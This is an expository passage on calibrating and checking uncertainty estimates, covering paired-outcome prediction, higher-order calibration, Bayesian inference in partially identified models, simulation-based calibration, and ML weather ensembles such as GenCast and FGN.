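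Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, trace the problem to F. M. Lord's work in psychology in the 1960s on how ability varies among people who have each answered only a few test questions. They prove that maximum likelihood, which picks the Q that makes the observed results most probable, also achieves an error of order 1/t when t is small compared with the logarithm of the number of people. It remains accurate with longer tests, while moment matching does not. They also point out that many different Qs can share the highest likelihood, so a single fitted curve may suggest more certainty than the data support.

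### Predicting pairs

A neural network can use the same information without sorting cases into bags first. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on two independent outcomes for each input, using the log score. The model predicts the first outcome, then predicts the second given the first. Because the outcomes are independent, the first changes the model's prediction of the second only if the model had incomplete information about their probabilities.

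Let p(y) be the model's probability for an answer y, and p(y | y) its probability for getting y again after seeing it once. The measure of uncertainty is

V = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

For heads from the fair bag, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the trick bag it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, the true variance. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's forecasts of pairs are calibrated in the frequency sense, V equals the variance of the true probability among the cases that the model cannot tell apart. Conversely, a model with the right means, variances and covariances of these probabilities yields calibrated forecasts of pairs.

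V also limits how often a forecast can be far from the true probability. In at least 95 percent of cases with a given V, the true probability lies within √(V/0.05) of the forecast, or about 0.14 when V is 0.001. This guarantee applies to the group as a whole, not to each case in it.

For yes/no outcomes, pairs can test even a model that is not calibrated. If the forecast is q and the true probability is p, the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) averages (p − q)², because the two outcomes are independent for a given case. A forecast of 0.7 for a fair coin gives an average of 0.04. A forecaster can therefore measure the average squared distance between forecasts and true probabilities without observing any true probability. The squared error for a single outcome does not isolate this distance because its average also includes p(1 − p), which is unknown. Johnson and colleagues use these products to widen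 or narrow a model's intervals until they are valid, without assuming how the probabilities depend on the input.

The test of V used small photographs, each labeled by more than 50 people, so that the share of people choosing each label could serve as the true probability. The table sums the results over ten labels. The last column shows the gap between predicted variance and actual squared error within groups of similar predictions; lower is better.

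| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Calibration error of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Gaussian-process network, own variance | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| Gaussian-process network, pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

The two Gaussian-process networks were equally accurate, so predicting pairs improved only the estimate of uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues then made the task harder by scrambling the middle of each picture and adding classes. The ensemble's squared error rose to 0.148, but its predicted variance stayed at 0.014. For the model that predicted pairs, the predicted variance rose to 0.153, close to the actual error of 0.150. An ensemble estimates uncertainty from how much its members disagree, and its eight networks may disagree very little if they all miss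 the same pattern.

For text, it is more useful to ask whether an answer could be correct at all. Let C = p(y)/p(y | y). Among the cases that a calibrated model cannot tell apart, the share where y has a true probability of zero is at most 1 − C. Let m be the average true probability of y across these cases, and let s be the share where that probability is above zero. The average of the squared probability is then at least m²/s. In a calibrated model, m equals p(y) and the average square equals p(y) × p(y | y), so s is at least C. In the trick bag, C is 0.5, and heads is impossible for half of the coins.

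Johnson and colleagues tested this bound on a small language model trained to make true statements about the digits of π, such as whether a given digit is even. The share of false statements was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. But C was sometimes above 1, which cannot happen in a calibrated model, and in rare cases it was around 10,000 or more. The guarantees depend on calibration over all possible pairs of sentences, which is hard to achieve.

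*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to numerical outcomes, where the covariance of the two predicted outcomes replaces V. Without the tide table, journey times have a variance of 84. The mean journey is 40 minutes on high-water mornings and 32 on the others, so 16 of the 84 comes from not knowing the tide. The covariance of two journey times from the same morning is also 16. Most data sets have only one outcome per input. Foglia and colleagues prove that using the same outcome twice makes the covariance equal the total variance, here 84, so it no longer separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

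The two outcomes must also be independent given the case. If both trips fall within the same closure, their times will agree even when the forecaster knows the exact probability of a closure. Similarly, if two doctors confer and agree on a label for an ambiguous scan, it will look like a clear scan that the model cannot read.

### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues generalize the idea from pairs to any number of outcomes. They call a model higher-order calibrated if, among all cases that receive a forecast Q, the true probabilities follow the distribution Q. Such a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true average over those cases. A weaker version, k-th-order calibration, requires only that the model forecast the results of k independent outcomes correctly, which an observer can check. If a model meets this requirement with an error of at most ε, its distance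 from full higher-order calibration is at most

ε + L/(2√k)

where L is the number of possible labels and the distance adds up the errors on all of them. For a yes/no outcome and 100 observations per case, the second term is 0.1, or 0.05 in the probability of "yes".

A small k can be enough for some purposes. If we measure aleatoric uncertainty by 4p(1 − p), its average is twice the rate at which two outcomes disagree, so k = 2 is enough. This measure is 1 for the fair bag and 0 for the trick bag. Shannon entropy is not a polynomial in p, so estimating it accurately takes more outcomes per case.

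Ahdritz and colleagues first trained an image classifier with one label per picture. They then took pictures from the set with more than 50 labels each, grouped them by the classifier's top answer and its confidence, and used half of them to learn how the labels varied within each group. On the other half, the error in estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell as they used more labels per picture, and using more than two gave a clear improvement. For three of the groups with the highest entropy, the estimates were 0.46, 0.47 and 0.50, against true averages of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.51. People easily identified the pictures with mostly epistemic uncertainty, which tended to show objects from odd angles or very close up. They disagreed about the pictures with mostly aleatoric uncertainty, which were largely of poor quality.

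The method needs several independent outcomes for each case. Crowdsourced labels can provide them, and so can a large model that a smaller one is learning to imitate, but a patient's health outcome occurs only once. The amount of data it may need also grows quickly, in proportion to Lᵏ.

Two papers from 2026 address how to check a model's stated variance. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that reports a mean m and a variance σ² for each yes/no case. Each case has two observed outcomes, each coded 1 for yes or 0 for no. Among cases with the same report, the average outcome should be m, and the average product of the two outcomes should be m² + σ². If a model reports a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0 for coins from the trick bag, the average product should be 0.25 but is actually 0.5, so the corrected variance is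 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25.

Nearly every case may have its own report, which leaves nothing to average. Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to the reports, which makes both averages smooth functions that a polynomial can fit. The error in the estimated miscalibration then shrinks like 1/√n with n cases, apart from a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no method can improve on 1/√n. The guarantee covers only the model with noise added.

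*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test called epistemic calibration that needs only one outcome per case. Among cases that receive the same Q, the event should happen as often as the mean of Q implies. The test can detect a model that is right on average when it forecasts 0.7 but too high whenever it also reports a wide spread. But it does not check the spread itself. A model that describes every coin in the fair bag as "always heads or always tails, with equal probability" passes, because half of the tosses land heads. Hoarau also states the condition as a match between the variance of Q and the average squared distance of its probabilities from the observed frequency. That average equals the variance of Q plus the squared error of its mean, so the two match whenever the mean is right, whatever the variance.

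### From joint predictions to beliefs

For a single coin there is no true Q, but a forecaster's predictions can still reveal what the forecaster believes. The key result is a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s. Suppose someone assigns probabilities to every possible series of tosses, of any length, and the order of heads and tails within a series makes no difference to its probability. Then there is exactly one second-order distribution Q for which

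P(a series with s heads in n tosses) = E_Q[pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ]

Such a person predicts as if the coin had a fixed unknown probability of heads, drawn from Q. De Finetti took this to mean that talk of an unknown probability is a convenient way to describe predictions about things people can observe.

A prediction for one toss reveals only the mean of Q. Someone who is sure that the coin is fair and someone who considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible both give heads a probability of 0.5. But the first person gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/1,024, while the second gives it 1/11. After seeing s heads in n tosses, the first still gives heads a probability of 0.5 for the next toss, while the second gives it (s + 1)/(n + 2).

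The theorem suggests a way to extract Q from any model that predicts the next outcome from earlier ones. The model predicts a toss, we draw a result with that probability and add it to the record, and we repeat this thousands of times. The share of heads in the simulated series is one draw from Q, and the shares from many such series show its shape. With the rule (s + 1)/(n + 2), the shares spread evenly between 0 and 1.

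Joint predictions also avoid the obstacle that Bengs and colleagues found. Under a strictly proper score on a series of k tosses, a forecaster with belief Q minimizes the score it expects only by reporting the joint probabilities that follow from Q. This gives the forecaster a reason to be honest about the first k moments of its belief, even when the belief concerns one coin.

A person can honestly report how uncertain they are and still be more or less uncertain than they should be. If the coin lands heads five times in ten tosses, the person who was sure that it was fair gave the observed series a probability of 1/1,024, and the person with an open mind gave it 1/2,772, so the first person gets the better log score. If the coin lands heads nine times, their probabilities are 1/1,024 and 1/110, and the second person gets the better score. Each score depends on how this coin happened to land,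 so it cannot establish how uncertain either person should have been beforehand.

The theorem also has conditions that a trained model may not meet. If a model's probabilities depend on the order of the outcomes, no Q represents them. The theorem can also fail for short series. If one red card and one black card are shuffled and dealt, either order is equally likely but the colors never match, whereas two tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is drawn from any Q match at least half the time. Models trained on pairs can also make predictions that no Q could produce. Some of Johnson and colleagues' networks produced negative variances after overfitting a small data set, and the researchers added a penalty to discourage such variances.

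## How can beliefs about something never observed be formed and checked?

Someone who knows only the driver's journey times can still hold a belief about what share of closures are due to ships and what share to repairs. Bayes' rule combines a prior, the belief held before seeing the data, with the probability of the data under each hypothesis. The resulting belief, called the posterior, may differ greatly from the prior in one respect and not at all in another.

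### What the data change and what they leave alone

Let c be the probability that the bridge is shut, and s the share of closures that ships cause, so that ships shut the bridge with probability cs. The true values are c = 0.3 and s = 2/3. Journey times depend only on c, so

p(c, s | data) ∝ p(data | c) p(c) p(s | c)

The data appear only in a factor that does not contain s. For any given c, therefore,

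p(s | c, data) = p(s | c)

Beliefs about c converge on the truth, while beliefs about s, given c, stay the same as in the prior. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, Moon and Schorfheide (2009) trace this observation back at least to work by Joseph Kadane in 1974.

Suppose three people begin with no idea about c. The first also considers every value of s equally plausible. The second has the beliefs the first would have after learning that, of eight other closures, seven were for repairs and one was for a ship. The third has the beliefs the first would have if seven were for ships and one was for repairs. The table gives their beliefs about cs, the probability of a closure for a ship, which is really 0.2.

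| Prior belief about s | Mean of cs before any data | Mean with unlimited data | Central 95 percent range with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.29 |
| Mostly repairs | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Mostly ships | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.29 |

All three learn that the bridge is shut on 30 percent of mornings, so they know that cs is at most 0.3, but they never agree on its value. The second person's range excludes the true value, and a longer log would not correct the range.

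Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes this as the absence of a "Bayesian free lunch". A Bayesian analysis is always possible if the prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is 1, but the data will leave the distribution of some quantity unchanged, in this case s. If the prior is improper, the posterior may be improper too, and then it assigns no usable probabilities.

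Data on c can still change beliefs about s if the prior links the two. Someone who thinks bridges that shut often tend to be on busy shipping routes would raise their estimate of s after learning that c is large. The journey times justify that change only if the assumed link is right.

A flat prior may not be neutral either. Suppose a fourth person considers the number of ship closures per repair closure equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. That person is therefore 90 percent sure that ships cause more than half of all closures. Moon and Schorfheide warn that such changes of scale can produce strong, unintended opinions, and that the choice of prior matters even in large samples.

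In small samples, the choice of prior may matter less than ordinary sampling error. Moon and Schorfheide simulated markets in which two firms decide whether to enter. When there is room for only one, the model does not determine which firm enters, so they tried three priors for the probability that it is the first. With 50 markets, the choice of prior had some effect on beliefs about the firms' profits, but uncertainty about how often each pattern of entry occurs had a larger one. That uncertainty shrinks as the number of markets grows, so the prior accounts for more of what remains.

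### One distribution or bounds

The data locate only a range, and the main argument for reporting a distribution rather than only the range is that decisions often need one. Suppose the harbour could move its ships to the afternoon at a cost equivalent to 4 minutes per morning journey. Each ship closure delays the driver by 20 minutes, so the benefit is 20cs, which lies between 0 and 6 minutes. Under the flat prior the expected benefit is 3 minutes, so the change is not worth making. Someone who knows only the bounds and wants to limit the worst possible loss would make the change, because 4 minutes is less than 6.

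A distribution also contains more information than a range. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* (2010) points out that one can always estimate the range from the posterior, but not the reverse.

Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, asks whether the extra information is useful. One example is a trial in which some patients never take the treatment and others always do, whatever the trial assigns them. Nobody observes how the first group would fare with the treatment or how the second would fare without it. If these groups make up 40 percent of patients, the bounds on the average effect are 0.4 apart, for example 0.3 and 0.7. With flat priors for the two unobserved recovery rates, the posterior has a flat top and sloping sides, because an effect near either bound requires both rates to be extreme.

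The exact shape depends on the group sizes. The flat top runs from 0.35 to 0.65 if the groups are 35 and 5 percent of patients, but only from 0.45 to 0.55 if they are 25 and 15 percent. The trial reveals these sizes, so the data can change the posterior's shape even when the bounds stay the same.

Gustafson then drew many cases from the prior and measured the posterior density at the true effect. In two examples, this density was typically 10 to 15 percent higher than that of simpler distributions over the same range. This comparison favors the Bayesian, who used the same prior that generated the cases. In a further test, Gustafson generated the group sizes from a very different distribution, and the Bayesian still did better than someone with a flat distribution between the bounds. But the Bayesian was bound to do better, because the unobserved recovery rates still followed the Bayesian's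 prior and the group sizes could be learned from the trial, so the posterior remained exactly right.

A wrong prior for the unobserved part can lower the density at the true value much more than a good prior raises it. At the true ship share of 2/3, the flat prior has a density of 1 and the "mostly ships" prior has a density of 1.4. The "mostly repairs" prior has a density of 0.022, about 46 times lower than the flat prior's.

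Bounds have the advantage that they do not depend on such opinions. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) recommends inference about the range when a prior within it is hard to specify or goes against the purpose of the analysis. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) prove that in large samples the narrowest Bayesian intervals leave out parts of the estimated range, while confidence intervals extend beyond it. A confidence interval must cover the true value with the stated probability wherever in the range that value lies, whereas a Bayesian interval need only do so on average over the prior.

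An intermediate option for a Bayesian is to attach probabilities to the range itself, which requires no opinion about s. *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* (2016), a different work from Gustafson's, takes this approach. If the bridge was shut on 300 of 1,000 mornings, a flat prior for c gives a probability of about 9 percent that the range for cs extends beyond 0.32. Another option, which *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) attributes to Kitagawa, is to report the lowest and highest posterior probabilities over a class of priors. For example, if everyone consulted expects ships to cause between 40 and 80 percent of closures, the expected value of cs is between 0.12 and 0.24.

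### Beliefs trained to predict

Some recent methods choose a distribution over parameters for the quality of its predictions instead of using Bayes' rule. The method in Lai, Linero and Yao (2026), *Predictive variational inference*, starts with a model p(y | θ) and looks for the distribution q(θ) whose averaged forecast

∫ p(y | θ) q(θ) dθ

has the best score on the data under a chosen proper scoring rule.

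Suppose we model outcomes as normal with an unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of 1, but the true outcomes have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With more data, the Bayesian posterior shrinks to θ = 0. Its forecasts are too narrow, and their 95 percent intervals contain only 67 percent of outcomes. The predictive method instead converges on a normal distribution for θ with a standard deviation of √3. Its forecasts are right because the model's variance of 1 and the variance of 3 in θ add up to the true variance of 4.

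If θ varies from case to case, q can describe that variation. Lai and colleagues analyze simulated microscope images of molecules whose bond angle varies. The Bayesian posterior narrows to one angle, while their method recovers the spread of angles. But in the normal example, q would be the same if every case had θ = 0 and the noise were larger than the model assumed, so good predictions do not show which explanation is right.

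Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the best q may not be unique. If a model can vary both its mean and its standard deviation, different combinations can produce the same forecasts. They add a penalty that pulls q towards the prior or the Bayesian posterior, and argue that the remaining freedom helps prediction. When the model is correct and identifiable, q narrows to the true parameter value, so a spread that persists with more data is a sign that something in the model is wrong.

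Procházka (2026), in *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors*, reaches a similar conclusion about the weights in the last layer of a neural network. The usual training loss, the negative evidence lower bound, is the sum of the predictive log scores, the KL divergence from the prior and a term that Procházka calls the binding. For each observation y, the binding is

(average of −log p(y | f)) − (−log of the average p(y | f))

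where f is the network's output and both averages are over the uncertain weights. This is never negative, and it penalizes spread in the outputs. Without it, training can widen the distribution of weights to improve the forecasts.

A network might predict how many ships pass each day using a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean. If the mean is 10 but the true variance is 40, predictive training can widen the distribution over the weights to supply the missing 30. The daily counts would vary just as much with more data, so this spread would not shrink as doubt about the weights would be expected to. Procházka therefore describes the learned spread as leftover variation in the outcomes, not as posterior or epistemic uncertainty.

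Removing the binding can greatly improve forecasts. In controlled experiments, it typically improved the log score by tenths of a unit for normally distributed outcomes and by one to tens of units for counts that varied more than a Poisson distribution allows. A check based only on the errors of the network's point predictions correctly indicated whether there would be a gain on 24 of the 25 count data sets with a clear result, while always expecting a gain would have been right on 18. For counts, Procházka first recommends the simpler step of giving the outcome distribution its own parameter for extra variation.

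### Training inside a simulator

Predictive training scores only what the forecaster can observe. In a simulator, the hidden value is known, so training can score beliefs about it directly. The procedure draws a hidden value from the prior, simulates data from it, gives the data to the model, and scores the model's distribution at the hidden value. *Bayesian Score Calibration for Approximate Models* (Bon, Nott and colleagues, 2023) proves that under a strictly proper rule, the exact posterior gets the best average score if the candidate models include it.

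Drawing a hidden value and then data produces each pair with the same probability as drawing the data first and then a hidden value from the posterior. So among simulations with the same data, the hidden values are draws from the posterior. For the sensor that is wrong 20 percent of the time, a model trained on such pairs learns the correct probability that the bridge is open, which is 0.90 after a report of "open" and 0.37 after a report of "shut".

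Bon and colleagues use the theorem to correct fast approximations to slow models. They fit the fast model to each simulated data set and learn how to shift and stretch its posterior to get the best energy score. This takes hundreds of runs of the slow simulator, while many other methods need hundreds of thousands. However, shifting and stretching may not be enough to recover the exact posterior.

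The guarantee covers the posterior under the simulator's assumptions. If the simulated bridge is open 90 percent of the time instead of 70, the model learns probabilities of 0.97 and 0.69, and its score in the simulator is still the best possible. Real data can reveal this error, because the real sensor reports "open" less often than the simulated one. If the simulator instead has the wrong split between ships and repairs (0.05 and 0.25), the model learns that a slow journey has a 1/6 chance of being due to a ship, when the true chance is 2/3, and real data cannot reveal the mistake.

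### Posteriors that are too narrow

Even with a perfect simulator, training may not produce the exact posterior. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues tested seven methods on seven problems in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (2021), including models of epidemics, particle collisions and gravitational waves. They used between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations per problem. For each method they measured coverage, the share of cases in which a region with a stated probability contains the true value. For example, if a normal posterior has the right centre but half the right spread, its 95 percent intervals contain the true value only 67 percent of the time.

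Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but running many did not guarantee that a method would avoid it. Methods that build a posterior for one data set in several rounds did worse than those that train a single network for all data sets. Hermans and colleagues suggest that an early mistake can lead a multi-round method to stop simulating plausible values, which makes the next round even more overconfident.

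Checking these methods also takes a lot of computation, because each test case requires a new run of the whole procedure. Hermans and colleagues could use only 300 test cases for them, compared with at least 5,000 for the single networks. Even so, a full evaluation took about 2,800 days of processor time on average, compared with 200 for the single networks.

Averaging five independently trained networks consistently raised coverage above that of a typical single network, though the average could still be overconfident. Users can also relabel a network's regions. If its 99 percent regions contain the truth 95 percent of the time, they can be reported as 95 percent regions.

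Hermans and colleagues argue that it is better for a posterior to be too wide than too narrow, since science advances by ruling out hypotheses and a narrow posterior can rule out the true one. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) returns to this argument and describes perfect approximation as unfeasible but avoiding overconfidence as a realistic goal. It also notes that score-based methods, a newer kind of generative model, came into use only after the original tests. The preference for wide posteriors suits a search for a particle's mass better than a driver's choice of route, where a probability too close to 0.5 can do as much harm as one too far from it.

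### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, give a general test of whether a program computes posteriors correctly:

1. Draw a hidden value from the prior.
2. Simulate data from that value.
3. Run the program on the data and take L independent draws from its posterior.
4. Record the rank of the hidden value, which is the number of draws below it.
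5. Repeat many times and check that every rank from 0 to L is equally common.

If the program is correct, the hidden value and the L posterior draws all come from the same distribution given the data, so the hidden value is equally likely to have any of the L + 1 possible ranks among them. For example, suppose the hidden value is the probability that the bridge is open, and the data are ten journey times. With nine posterior draws there are ten possible ranks, so each should occur about 100 times in 1,000 repetitions.

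The shape of the histogram helps diagnose errors. If posteriors are too narrow, the hidden value falls outside the range of the draws too often, and the histogram is high at both ends. For a normal posterior with the right centre and 0.7 times the right spread, ranks 0 and 9 would each occur about 170 times instead of 100. If posteriors are too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle. If the draws tend to be too low, high ranks are too common.

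A single simulation can't replace this test. A correct 95 percent interval misses the true value one time in twenty, while one that is far too wide almost never does, so one success or failure is weak evidence about the program.

However, a program that ignores the data and returns the prior also passes. The hidden value and the draws then all come from the prior, so the ranks are uniform and coverage is perfect. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) proves that programs that ignore only part of the data can also pass.

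Their remedy is to rank a quantity that depends on the data as well as the hidden value. They recommend the likelihood, which is the probability of the simulated data given the hidden value. Suppose the probability p that a bridge is open has a flat prior, the data consist of one journey, and the program returns a draw from the prior. The true p exceeds the draw two thirds of the time after a fast journey and one third of the time after a slow one. The two cases are equally common, so the errors cancel and the ranks of p look perfect. But in both cases the likelihood is higher for the true p than for the draw two thirds of the time, so the errors no longer cancel when the likelihood is ranked.

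Modrák and colleagues tested this on a model with two unknown means and three data points. When the program ignored all the data, the likelihood ranks showed large deviations after a handful of simulations. When it ignored one of the three points, detecting the error took about 20 simulations. With 20 data points and one ignored, the likelihood of the whole data set showed only a small deviation after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the missing point revealed the error fairly quickly. They also prove that every wrong posterior can be detected from the ranks of some quantity, but computing the quantity used in their proof requires the correct posterior.

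Hermans and colleagues suggest also checking the average of log(posterior/prior) at the hidden value. For the sensor with a 20 percent error rate, the average is 0.16 for the correct posterior and 0 for a program that returns the prior.

*Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) aims to use such simulations to produce roughly calibrated intervals as well as to find faults. But neither the test nor the correction can show that the prior is right, because the simulations draw the hidden values from that prior. For example, someone certain that ships cause one closure in six would pass every version of the test, whether or not that is true.

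### Checks against the world

Talts and colleagues, and Modrák and colleagues, therefore recommend checking the model against real data as well. A posterior predictive check simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the observed data. If a model fixes the probability of an open bridge at 0.9, it predicts that the sensor will report "open" 74 percent of the time. Over 1,000 mornings the observed figure will be close to 62 percent, about eight standard errors lower, so the model fails the check. The model with the wrong split between ships and repairs passes, because it predicts exactly the right journey times.

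Varying the prior can reveal this kind of weakness by showing which conclusions rest on the data, but it cannot supply the answer. In the first table, changing the prior moves the estimate of cs from 0.06 to 0.24 but leaves the estimated closure rate at 0.30. Agreement across priors is less informative if they all share an assumption, such as that the two bridges on a longer route shut independently.

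The most direct check is to wait until someone reveals the hidden value. If the harbour publishes the cause of each closure at the end of the year, a proper score can compare the probabilities that forecasters gave at the time. Each closure adds, on average, a KL divergence of 0.62 to the evidence for a forecaster who said 2/3 for ships over one who said 1/6, so ten closures would typically give odds of nearly 500 to 1.

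But the published cases must be representative. If the harbour records every repair closure but only half of the ship closures, ships will appear to cause 50 percent of closures instead of 67.

When the hidden variable is never disclosed, an independent measurement may substitute for disclosure, as antibody surveys do for unrecorded infections. For the bridge, this could be a radio receiver that detects passing ships. Suppose it registers a ship during 80 percent of ship closures and, by coincidence, during 10 percent of repairs. If s is the share of closures caused by ships, the receiver will register a ship during 0.1 + 0.7s of all closures. If it registers one during 57 percent of them, s is about 0.67. If the true rate during repairs were 20 percent, the receiver would register a ship during 60 percent of closures, and anyone still assuming 10 percent would estimate s at 0.71. The error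 rates have to come from closures with known causes, but a few dozen of those may be easier to obtain than a complete record.

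## What happens in weather, epidemic and language-model forecasting?

Weather forecasters can compare their predictions with readings from thousands of stations within days. Epidemiologists often see only reported infections, and language-model developers can check some answers but not others. A good score on recorded outcomes therefore supports different conclusions in each field.

### Why squared error blurs weather maps

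Suppose a storm will drop 20 millimeters of rain on one of two neighboring towns, with equal probability, and leave the other dry. A forecast that picks the wrong town is off by 20 millimeters in both, because it misses the rain in one and predicts rain that never falls in the other. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) uses the weather forecasters' term for this, a "double penalty." Picking one town gives a total squared error of 800 if the pick is wrong and 0 if it is right, or 400 on average. Forecasting 10 millimeters for both towns always gives a total of 200. Squared error therefore favors a forecast of light rain in both towns, which this storm cannot produce.

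The paper also sets up a general case. Let the real departure from normal weather have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the forecast departure have standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ with the real one. The expected squared error is

1 − 2ρσ + σ²

which is lowest at σ = ρ. If a model can predict a feature only with a correlation of 0.5, its best forecast shows the feature at half its real strength.

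A weather model trained on squared error keeps large waves but smooths away smaller features such as storms. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a wave of amplitude A that the forecast puts in the wrong place has an average squared error of A²(1 − cos d), where d is the displacement as an angle and a full wavelength is 360 degrees. Leaving the wave out gives an error of A²/2. Including it at full strength is therefore better only if the forecast misplaces it by less than a sixth of its wavelength. The limit is about 1,300 kilometers for a wave 8,000 kilometers long, but only 33 kilometers for a wave 200 kilometers long.

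A blurred rainfall map may be an excellent estimate of the mean at every location, but it does not give the probability of heavy rain at any of them. An accurate point prediction therefore does not determine the distribution of observed rainfall.

To estimate such probabilities, forecasters use an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible future. A diffusion model can produce these forecasts by starting from random noise and refining it step by step into a weather map. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reports that its diffusion model beat the leading physics-based ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 97.4 percent of 1,320 targets. ECMWF's *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) instead trains a model on the CRPS, and that model outperformed the same physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times.

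The choice between the two may matter less than it seems. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) reports that one general design worked well whether trained with diffusion, a related method called stochastic interpolants, or the CRPS. The interpolant version beat GenCast on most variables.

### A model trained on one site at a time

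A sum of separate scores for each site does not constrain the dependence between sites, as in the example of rain at two sites. A model trained on such a sum could therefore produce ensemble members with weather that is plausible at each location but impossible across the whole map. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used this kind of loss in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* and still got good maps.

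The FGN model predicts the weather six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in to reach 15 days. For each step of each ensemble member, it draws 32 random numbers, which adjust layers throughout the network that rescale its internal values. The same adjustment rules apply everywhere on the globe. The output has 87 million numbers, but for a given starting state all the variation in them comes from those 32. Four separately trained networks each supply a quarter of the ensemble. In training, each network produces two samples per case, and the loss is their CRPS, computed separately for each location, variable and height and then averaged.

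FGN's CRPS was lower than GenCast's on 99.9 percent of targets, and 6.5 percent lower on average. FGN also generated a 15-day forecast eight times faster, because GenCast is a diffusion model and has to run its network many times per step.

These scores do not test dependence, so Alet and colleagues also scored averages and maximums over areas from 120 to 3,828 kilometers across. In the two-site example, if rain always falls at both sites or neither, the share of wet sites is always 0 or 1. A forecast that treats the sites as independent assigns a 50 percent probability to a share of one half, and a score on the average would penalize it. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7 percent on area averages and 7.5 percent on area maximums. It was also 4.8 percent better on wind speed, which depends on two wind components that are scored separately in the loss. Its tropical cyclone tracks three days ahead were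 about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead, although part of that gain came from using shorter time steps.

A small example shows how shared random numbers can help. Suppose a model forecasts temperatures at two towns from a single random number z:

x₁ = m₁ + s₁z, x₂ = m₂ + s₂z

Separate CRPS scores determine m₁, m₂ and the sizes of s₁ and s₂, but not whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The towns must therefore move together perfectly or in perfect opposition, and the loss is the same either way. A network that applies the same rules to both towns will probably give s₁ and s₂ the same sign if the towns' conditions are similar. With 32 random numbers, the model can represent many more patterns, including partial correlations, but all patterns that give each site the right distribution still have the same loss.

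Alet and colleagues offer a similar explanation but call it speculation. They suggest that, with so few random numbers and so much sharing, the easiest way to get every location right is to model how the locations vary together. They also state that the loss does not guarantee that a model will learn this joint variation.

One version of FGN used a single network of GenCast's size, GenCast's 12-hour time step and training on one step at a time. It still beat GenCast on more than 90 percent of targets and generally did better on the tests of dependence. FGN's good maps therefore do not depend on its larger size, its four networks or its training on longer forecasts. But this version kept the shared random numbers, so the comparison does not isolate their effect. Isolating it would require a test that changes only the noise. AIFS-CRPS adjusts its layers with separate noise at each location,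 but it also differs from FGN in other ways.

### Where the maps go wrong

The best evidence that the shared random numbers make forecasts at different locations vary together may come from a later model's errors. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) scaled up the same approach. In its temperature forecasts for weather stations, one ensemble member tends to be too warm over the whole globe while another is too cold, and these errors change every six hours, when the model draws new random numbers. The forecasts also contain hexagonal patterns that match the network's internal grid, most visibly in rain and station temperatures. Rasp and colleagues explain that scoring each location separately lets the model "cheat" on how locations vary together.

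These forecasts still give a usable probability of frost in one city, because the probabilities at each location are largely unaffected, but they would probably give too high a probability that two cities on different continents are both unusually cold. For rainfall, Rasp and colleagues found no systematic loss of skill over larger areas.

Training on whole maps does not guarantee the right dependence either. In *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, Howard and Barnes (2026) trained a diffusion model to forecast sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. At every lead time, its average CRPS was better than that of random draws from the same week in past years. Its variogram score, which compares differences between gauges, was worse than that of the random draws, but the energy score did not reveal this problem.

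The tide-gauge model had only 26 years of data, but Howard and Barnes found that the gap between the two kinds of skill persisted in a simplified simulation of the atmosphere with the equivalent of 170 years. An ensemble made with the simulation's true equations had a much smaller gap. They conclude that the problem is specific to learned models. That conclusion may be too broad to draw from two small systems, especially as FGN did well on area averages, but their results do show that a good CRPS and a good energy score do not establish that a joint forecast is right.

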